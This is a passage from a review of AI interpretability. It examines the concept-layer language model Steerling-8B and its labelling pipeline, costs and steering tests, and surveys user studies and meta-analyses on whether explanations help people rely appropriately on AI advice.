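Nativeness, agreement and validity together make an explanation causally faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the variable does. Interpretation and coverage make it semantically faithful, meaning that the words describe the variable correctly and the explained part is large enough to matter. When a variable leaks other information, its explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. In the paper's example, a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender, so the explanation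 can predict exactly what happens when someone suppresses the variable and still give it a misleading name.

### Labels for more than a trillion tokens

A concept layer needs labelled text, and the team found no list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so it built a pipeline called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and the language model Mistral Small 3.1 attached short tags to each passage. Software then grouped the 14 million different tags by similarity and discarded incoherent groups. Mistral named the remaining groups, and a last step merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, from broad themes to tones of voice. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens in 11 billion passages.

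The labels are noisy. A language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to passages kept out of the smaller model's training. Its ratings averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. People who rated small samples from the pipeline gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model did.

Because language models had written, assigned and graded the labels, the team also ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators, shown only these words, recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and called the list incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.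 Names borrowed from other, similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

The study shows that the names suit the labelled text, but not that each variable in the model represents the concept it is named for, because the annotators never saw Steerling's internal activity. A more direct test lists the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly in the trained model and has a language model rate how well they match the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, but a variable can promote the right words and represent something else as well.

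Barbiero and colleagues used images to show that labels from a capable model can be wrong. They made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested whether three vision-language models could order them by redness. For CLIP, they compared each image with the word "red". They asked Moondream2 and Qwen2 which of two images was redder. All three models produced orderings that clearly differed from the true one, and Moondream2's and Qwen2's answers could change when the two images swapped places.

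Moondream2 made the most errors, even though its image encoder had the information it needed. When the researchers arranged reference pictures by redness and matched each test picture to the one with the most similar activity in the encoder, the resulting order was perfect. The test covered only one colour on one digit, and Atlas labels text rather than pictures. Still, a model can answer wrongly about a concept that its internal activity represents well, which is a reason to check machine-made labels against known cases.

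### Training on gaps

Steerling is a masked diffusion model, whereas most language models write from left to right. During training, it learns to restore a random share of the tokens that have been hidden. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in one at a time, each time choosing the one it is most confident about. When the block is full, it starts the next. As with masked fine-tuning, training on hidden tokens lets a user hide a word in the prompt and measure the effect without breaking the validity condition.

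However, Steerling computes the scores it shows to users with Integrated Gradients, using the hidden token as the baseline. Training included the two ends of the path from the baseline to the actual word, but not the mixtures of the two in between, although Madsen and colleagues argue that the path runs through states the model was trained on. The validity argument is therefore stronger for hiding a word outright than for these scores.

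### The concept layer

At each position, the transformer turns the text into a vector $h$, from which an output layer computes a score for every possible token. Steerling's concept layer sits between them and splits the vector:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon .$$

Here $k_i$ is the activity of labelled concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction the model learned for it. The second sum covers about 100,000 unnamed concepts in the same way, which the model finds during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts don't capture. The output layer is linear, so the score of token $y$ splits into the same parts, and labelled concept $i$ contributes $k_i (K_i \cdot W_y)$, where $W_y$ are the token's output weights. If concept A has an activity of 0.5 and $K_A \cdot W_y$ is 5, it adds 2.5 to the token's score.

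This sum is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the parts would add up to $h$ even if every direction were random. Changing $k_A$ affects the score only if the residual keeps its old value, since recomputing the residual would cancel the change. The formula alone therefore gives only a weak form of nativeness, and training has to make the model depend on its concepts. It does this partly by randomly dropping parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

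Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the public release announcement, reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence of dependence than the exact sum is. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design with no residual, but in later comparisons, omitting the residual reduced capability enough that the team kept it.

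The Atlas labels give the concepts in a passage but not the words that express them. Training therefore combines the activities $k_{i,t}$ at the hidden tokens $t$ of a passage into the probability that concept $i$ appears at least once,

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t}),$$

and compares this with the label. Activities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.84, whichever of the three tokens has the 0.8. The labels thus support a claim about a passage better than a claim about a particular word in it.

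Early in training, the team limited leakage by passing the true labels to the output layer instead of the predicted activities. True labels are not available when the model is in use, so the team gradually reduced this substitution to zero, after which leakage is possible again. A further penalty discourages overlap between the labelled and unlabelled concepts, but it would not detect a "sports" variable that also encodes gender.

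Measured coverage was 0.876 in the base model. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, which have no description. If concept B were unlabelled, a reader could understand only 2.5 of the 4.0 points, or 62.5%, but reported coverage would still be 87.5%. Coverage also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If the labelled concepts add 6, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 3, the score is again 4. The concepts supply a net 1 of those 4 points, but coverage is 11/14, or 79%.

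### What the explanations cost in capability

To measure how much the concept layer worsens prediction, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model, left-to-right and masked diffusion, each with and without the layer. They used the same training data throughout and four compute budgets per family, spanning three orders of magnitude, with four to six model sizes at each budget. For each family they fitted a power law $L = aC^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the best prediction loss at compute $C$. The concept layer changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models, so loss fell slightly faster with compute.

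The researchers say the slope is steeper because the concept layer handicaps the smallest models. The layer, which covers more than 33,000 concepts, makes up about 89% of a model whose transformer has 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling. They summarise the performance penalty as a small, fixed offset. The evidence that it is fixed is thin, since each power law is fitted to four points. Another fit estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For left-to-right models, this estimate is 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it. Taken literally, these estimates imply that interpretable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones, but this is more likely an artefact of extrapolating from small models.

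The fit did predict Steerling's own loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72. Measures of interpretability also improved with compute, as larger runs detected concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through the concept layer. In the full-size run, however, scores on MMLU, a test of exam questions, began falling at about the midpoint, and the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts rose sharply in the last third. The team blamed a schedule that hid too many tokens. It switched to a milder one for mid-training, which added 150 billion tokens, and MMLU rose from 29.8 to 46.4.

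The table compares the resulting base model with the open models chosen by Madsen and colleagues, all of which used 2 to 16 times more compute.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
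| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The paper's claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers refers to their mean score of 57.8. Steerling is 23% behind OLMo 2, the best of them. The models also differ in training data and method, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. Only the matched pairs in the scaling study can show the layer's effect, and those models were all much smaller. The peers date from 2023 to early 2025. The results show that a language model with a concept layer can perform respectably for its training budget, but not how much the layer would lower a frontier model's performance.

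### Steering

If the model uses its concepts, changing one should change what it writes. The researchers tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. To steer towards a concept, they added its direction to the transformer's internal activity at the hidden tokens, from a chosen layer upwards. A language model graded the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

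| Condition | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, roughly a third of the concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers injected them. Steerling had not been trained with such injections, so the test violated the paper's own validity condition. The team then added four short training phases that injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating them and for favouring words typical of them. Steering improved, but only matched the results of naming the concept in the prompt.

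The improvement shows that Steerling learned to respond to injections. It is weaker evidence that the same directions control its ordinary writing, because the extra phases trained the response that the test measures. Steering also differs from the edit in the worked example. The prediction that suppressing A lowers the score for "court" by 2.5 points holds for a change inside the concept layer. An injection further down passes through the rest of the transformer, so the list of contributions does not show its effect.

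### An outside examination

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, first released in June 2026, offers a general theory of interpretability and applies it to several models, including Steerling. For a model to be interpretable to a human user, the theory requires that each concept have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, that the prediction depend only on the concepts, and that the model combine them in a way the user can follow. Barbiero and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and IBM Research, are outside the Steerling team but not entirely disinterested, since they thank two of Steerling's authors for comments and propose a competing design.

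The researchers measured the second requirement by checking how many of the small internal changes that would alter a prediction also alter at least one of the $K$ most active concepts. The score is 0 if all of them do and 1 if none do. Steerling's score fell below 0.1 when $K$ was about 500, or 1.5% of the labelled concepts. By comparison, Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, scored above 0.8 when the researchers measured how much its predictions depended on its written reasoning.

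Five hundred concepts are far fewer than 33,000, but still too many for a reader to inspect for one prediction. When the researchers kept only the 16 most active concepts, predictions depended on exactly those 16 but became worse. The calculation behind the figure of 500 also left out the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show that 500 labelled concepts account for the full model's output.

They don't name the exact Steerling checkpoint they tested. They cite the public release under the title of the February announcement, which suggests they used the base model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens rather than the later version behind Clarity. The count of 500 is hard to reconcile with Madsen and colleagues' account of mid-training, which limited each position to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts. The test may have pooled many positions or run without that limit.

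Barbiero and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, with 623 concepts and between 4 and 10 million parameters. A model that predicted from concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model, and adding a residual closed most of the gap. On average, interventions on concepts affected the next token less in a Steerling-like model than in the other three concept-based designs. This may be partly because the researchers had to inject its concepts into early layers, whereas they could set the others directly. But when they suppressed a group of concepts in the Steerling-like model, the probability of the associated words fell almost to zero, a sharper response than in any other design.

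In their own design, the concept part trains on its own errors, unaffected by the residual, which learns only to correct what is left. The full model had the lowest perplexity of the four, and Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. I don't think this follows, because with the residual switched off, their model predicted about as badly as the one built on concepts alone. Most of its accuracy therefore came from the residual, which no concept explains.

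### What stays opaque

The concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. If Steerling wrongly writes that 17 times 24 is 418, the explanation may list "arithmetic" as the main contributor to the digits. But the mistake happened in the transformer below, which computed $h$ and set the activity of every concept, and the list doesn't describe that computation. Hiding parts of the prompt can show which words mattered, but not what the transformer did with them. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers specified questions, not every neuron or attention head.

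Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble what it has written. The February announcement describes this as tracing output to the training data that "drove" it. The paper claims only that the passages are similar to the output, and nothing shows that they caused it. For example, if the model gives the wrong date for a battle, the search may return articles about the battle that all give the right date.

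Even the similarity is indirect. Madsen and colleagues write that retrieval is meaningful if the scores reflect the model's own representation of the text, but the searchable index comes from the model that assigned the Atlas labels, and a small extra network translates Steerling's activity into that model's representation. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the original among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, which measures how well the index works as a search engine. Testing directly whether a passage caused an output would require retraining Steerling without it, and the original pretraining run took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

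## Experiments with people who use explanations

Guide Labs asked people whether its concept names suited lists of words, but not whether Steerling's explanations helped them do anything. Testing that requires an experiment in which people perform a task, and automatic tests are a poor substitute. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and reported that measures of a map's fidelity to the model typically disagree with its effect on people's performance. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that machine learning papers rarely include such experiments. Much of the evidence therefore comes from psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction.

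### What each task can show

A bank can test whether explanations of its credit model are useful by letting people study explained decisions and then asking them to predict the model's decisions on new applications. It has to hide the explanations during the test, because they may reveal the model's decision, as the position of L2X's selected pixel revealed the digit. If these people predict better than a group that saw the same decisions without explanations, they have learned something about the model from the explanations. They may still make no better decisions about loans, because someone can learn to predict a model's mistakes without noticing that they are mistakes.

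Finding a planted fault is closer to the work of developers and auditors. The researcher trains the model to rely on something irrelevant, such as the branch where the applicant filed the form, and asks participants whether they would deploy the model. The result depends heavily on what participants know beforehand, since checking for a suspected cue is much easier than working out whether anything is wrong. People may also notice an error and not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment with AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings, but they rarely revised their own ratings.

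In a decision task, participants see an application and the model's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and then decide. This resembles actual use more than the other tasks. The comparison group has to see the recommendation too, or researchers will attribute the benefit of the recommendation to the explanation.

A rejected applicant has a different task, which is to contest or change the decision. An experiment could ask participants to choose one change to an application and count how often the model then approves it. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem suggests that SHAP scores would be a poor guide to choosing that change. None of the studies in Müller's review used such a task, which is unsurprising because they tested image classifiers. The decision experiments described below don't use one either. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations help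 people challenge a decision.

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the model or how satisfied they are with its explanations. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it, and note that DARPA's programme made users' trust its main aim. Trust ratings can rise without any change in what people do, as can preferences like those Shi and colleagues collected for concept explanations. In a 2025 study described by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Martens and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP scores into short stories. People found the stories more convincing than the bare scores in 93% of cases. The stories also helped them understand the model's reasoning, but didn't affect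 whether they agreed with its decisions.

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct AI outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Overall accuracy can hide a change in either. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. A user who accepts every answer is right in 80 cases, and so is a user who rejects 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones.

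| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the user follows | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers the user rejects | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

Accuracy barely changes, but the share of errors that the user catches falls from 50% to 15%. The user agrees with the model in 95 cases instead of 80. A study that reported only accuracy would find almost no effect, and one that reported only agreement might count the increase as a success.

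Whether such a change is harmful depends on how good the model is. If the model is right with probability $a$, and the user follows right advice with probability $p$ and rejects wrong advice with probability $q$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,p + (1 - a)\,q .$$

In the example, explanations raise $p$ from 0.875 to 0.975 and lower $q$ from 0.5 to 0.15. The gain of $0.10a$ exceeds the loss of $0.35(1-a)$ only if $a$ is above about 0.78. If the bank's customers change and the model is right only 60% of the time, users who behave as before will decide correctly in 72.5% of cases without explanations and 64.5% with them. If following wrong advice costs five times as much as rejecting right advice, explanations raise the total cost of the original 100 cases from 60 units to 87.

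Making users more suspicious is not enough by itself. If a warning led the user to follow 60 of the 80 right answers and reject 14 of the 20 wrong ones, the user would catch more errors but make only 74 correct decisions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three interventions against over-reliance on a language model with 400 participants, who answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated quantities in pictures. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and in some contexts participants became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

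### Looking for faults in a model

Two older studies are still the main evidence on whether technically trained people can use explanations to find faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into census data on income. They then gave 11 other data scientists a printed tutorial and watched them explore the data and a model. Six worked with an additive model, whose curves they could read directly, and five with SHAP scores for an ensemble of trees.

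In one case, the researchers had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predicted income jumped at 38. Four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education, which can split the importance between them. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same category. They did better on broader questions. Ten saw that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present.

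The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped these 11 people or distracted them. The study also included a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model even after seeing something suspicious, and some did so when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often. The study included additive models, so its results also suggest that a readable structure isn't enough to make people understand a model.

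Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared people who knew what to look for with people who didn't. They trained image classifiers to associate one class with a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures of other classes and checked that the prediction switched to the associated class in more than 85% of cases. 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. The participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, TCAV scores for concepts, the most influential training pictures, or only the model's predictions.

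None of the three kinds of explanation helped participants detect the problem unless the researchers had told them about possible spurious cues. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cues were visible. TCAV has an advantage here because someone who suspects a tag can test for "tag" directly, whereas a heat map can highlight the tag only in a picture that contains it. On pictures without the tag, explanations of a faulty model and a sound one may look much alike. Ribeiro and colleagues' students had an easier task because the wolf pictures they examined contained snow.

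*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all. However, its evidence is a metric that compares explanations, and a person who has only one model to look at may miss a difference that the metric can detect.

### Heat maps and feature scores as advice

Early experiments on decision-making mostly found that the model's advice helped and the explanation added little. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people working alone, with a prediction, and with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to improve accuracy, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of a person's accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that in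 many studies reporting a benefit, the AI was much better than the participants, so removing the person would have improved the results even more. Its own experiments used tasks on which people and AI together did better than either alone, and explanations still gave no apparent benefit over displaying the AI's confidence.

HIVE, a 2022 framework by Kim and colleagues, tests visual explanations of image classification on people. According to Müller, participants did tasks such as classifying pictures, predicting the model's choice and saying whether they agreed with it. She cites HIVE as a case where saliency maps increased trust without improving the joint performance of people and AI, and where any help came only when the model was right. The second finding resembles the worked example, where explanations led the user to accept more right answers but not to catch more wrong ones.

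Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 55% reported benefits, 30% negative effects and 70% null effects, with some studies reporting more than one outcome. These percentages don't account for the studies' size or quality, and only about half of all 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance. Benefits were more common in tasks about the model than in tasks about the image. In tasks about the model, saliency maps usually helped when the model's prediction was wrong, perhaps because they showed the source of the error. In tasks about the image, they usually helped when the prediction was right. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference, which suggests that better heat maps alone won't change these results much.

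### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that an early one, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, covered 44 studies from 9 papers and found explanations more effective for text than for tables. Müller reports that the same meta-analysis found that people did better with explained AI advice than unassisted, but found no benefit over AI advice without explanations.

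*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' $g$ of 0.64. Hedges' $g$ is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, so if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.64 is a difference of 6.4 points. The combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.23$). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

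The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One experiment in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

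The newest meta-analysis covers almost entirely different experiments, all with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies and extract the data. Its October 2026 results draw on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. This time, the advantage over people alone was larger in experiments that included explanations ($p = 0.002$).

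This is weak evidence that explanations caused the improvement. The analysis compares experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two groups may differ in tasks, participants or models. The improvement over people alone was also larger when the AI was stronger, so explanations would look helpful if the stronger systems happened to provide them. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and call these results exploratory. They also don't report a corresponding effect of explanations when the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI.

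### Fluent explanations from language models

Marusich and colleagues tested explanations written by a language model on 320 people. Each participant made 20 predictions about either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. For each task, one group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw GPT-4o's reasons, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose.

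The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy ($p = 0.44$). People followed the AI more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave none, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants who saw extremely persuasive reasons took longer to decide after the text had appeared. About 30% of participants without explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral reasons and 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, but these differences were not significant.

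Explanations that argue both for and against an AI's answer may work better than those that argue only for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave five groups of 25 people difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

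| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | n/a |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 83.0% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% | 64.0% |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% | 56.5% |

People caught the fewest errors with the explanation they rated most helpful. They rejected wrong answers most often with the two-sided explanation, but the evidence for this is weak. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so even if all judgments were independent, the 7-point advantage over no explanation would have a standard error of about 7 points. The paper calls the two-sided version the only one that improved both rates, but its table shows that the summaries did too. Its introduction also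 says that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in the results false trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%, against 40.9–43.9% in the other groups).

Another 2026 experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues became known for a larger difference. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares the experiment's two versions. A hundred people did visual puzzles, choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Some worked alone, and the others saw an AI's answer with one of four kinds of support. When the AI was wrong, people who had read a fluent explanation recovered from the mistake 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who had seen the AI's stated probability of being right. When the AI was right, the explanation group agreed with it more often (84.2% against 75.8%).

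The first version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance on AI. The August 2026 revision, titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the two recovery rates but reported that the differences across the four kinds of support were not statistically significant ($p = 0.055$). Its abstract concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

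With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or exaggerated a small one, so a $p$ of 0.055 doesn't show that the kinds of support are equally good. A separate experiment with 27 people gives clearer evidence about confidence. Participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

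### Explanations that people can check

The same researchers also found a task on which explanations helped considerably. Eighty people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations written by a language model reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for those who saw explanations by human experts, 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, and 47.0% for those who saw its answer with a probability. The language-model group also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 35.0% for the probability group. On the visual puzzles, the probability group had recovered from more mistakes than the group that saw explanations.

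One likely reason, which SmarterArticles suggests, is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question against the question itself. A reader told that an argument confuses correlation with causation can reread the passage to check. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, readers have to translate it back into shapes, and many may not bother. But the task, the AI and the style of explanation all changed between the two experiments, so any of them could be responsible. Fok and Weld had already proposed in a 2023 review, which Müller cites, that explanations help only to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer.

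Source citations may help for a similar reason. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and its wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the text included sources or was visibly inconsistent. Sources let readers check the answer against something outside the model, and readers can recognise an inconsistency as a sign of error without outside knowledge.

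An explanation can also help by supplying information that the user lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deceptive texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they already knew from reading it, and their performance hardly improved. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that add most to what they know.

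People can't check stated confidence case by case, so its value depends on whether the numbers are right on average. A score of 80% is calibrated if answers with that score are right 80% of the time. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, miscalibrated scores improved accuracy by only about 2%, much less than calibrated ones. They also led people to accept wrong recommendations made with high confidence and reject right ones made with low confidence. The probabilities in the puzzle experiment were uncalibrated, so its 37.5% may understate what a well-calibrated score could do.

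The most direct evidence that ease of checking matters comes from five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of the explanations and the money at stake, and all three affected how much people over-relied on the AI. They concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain, and that earlier explanations may have failed to reduce over-reliance because they didn't make checking easier. Anyone can check a proposed path through a maze by tracing it to see whether it hits a wall, but a loan officer has no such test for a prediction that an applicant will default in three years, even with a perfectly faithful explanation of the model.

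## Surveys of research and practice, and what the law asks for

Researchers who propose an explanation method seldom test it on people. Estimates of the share of papers that report such a test range from about one in five to fewer than one in a hundred, and much of this difference comes from how the surveys chose and counted papers.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from six meetings of three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) held between 2023 and 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the papers mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. On average across the six meetings, 77% of papers proposed a new method, and 11% formally defined interpretability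 or explainability. Although 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% reported a study with users.

The researchers checked the labels by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with the model on 88% of them (22 of 25). The true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between about 69% and 97%. This uncertainty matters most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly labelled 12% of the papers without a user study as having one, the reported share would be 12% even if no paper included a user study. The model probably makes fewer mistakes on such a simple question, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm this. The labels also record only what a paper claims, so they don't distinguish careful experiments from careless ones.

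A much lower figure comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers with a term such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, of which 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". They read these 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the number as 126.)

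The 0.7% was calculated as if none of the other 18,001 papers included a test, but nobody read them. A paper was among the 253 only if it had a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 40 participants" but used none of the listed phrases would have counted as having no test.

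Part of the gap may be real, because the two surveys also covered different kinds of paper. The Scopus search included papers that merely apply an existing method, such as running SHAP on a model of crop yields, whereas Moshkovitz and colleagues kept only papers mainly about explainability. But 0.7% is a lower bound, so it doesn't establish the "fewer than 1%" in the title of Suh and colleagues' paper. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, close to what a smaller review found by reading the papers.

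| Survey | Papers | Who judged them | Share with tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine learning conferences | A language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from Scopus | Researchers, but only for 253 papers | At least 0.7% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 165 reports, mostly 2019–2021 | Researchers | 7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | Researchers | About 20% |

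The smaller review is Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, and the last row is a 2023 survey that Suh and colleagues cite. The share of papers with user studies also depends on the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to papers from two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing, and found user studies in about 19% of papers at one and 20% at the other. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

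Even the papers that involved people often provide weak evidence. Of the 128 such papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many measured plausibility rather than usefulness, because they did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable or compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

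### Thirty-four systems on a seven-level scale

In 33 of their 165 reports, Hoffman and colleagues found machine-generated explanations, covering 34 systems. They scored each system from 1 to 7 on how well it helps users work out how the AI behaves. A heat map of what the AI looked at is at level 1. Levels 2 and 3 add examples of successes and failures, level 4 gives the rules behind decisions, and level 5 gives the reasons for failures. At level 6 users can explore how a different input would change the result, and at level 7 they can also correct the system.

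Afroogh and colleagues cite this review as proof that most systems give shallow explanations, but the individual scores are more mixed. Nine systems scored at level 1, five at levels 2 and 3, six at level 4, twelve at level 6 and two at level 7. One level 6 system tells a rejected loan applicant that an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000 would have led to an offer.

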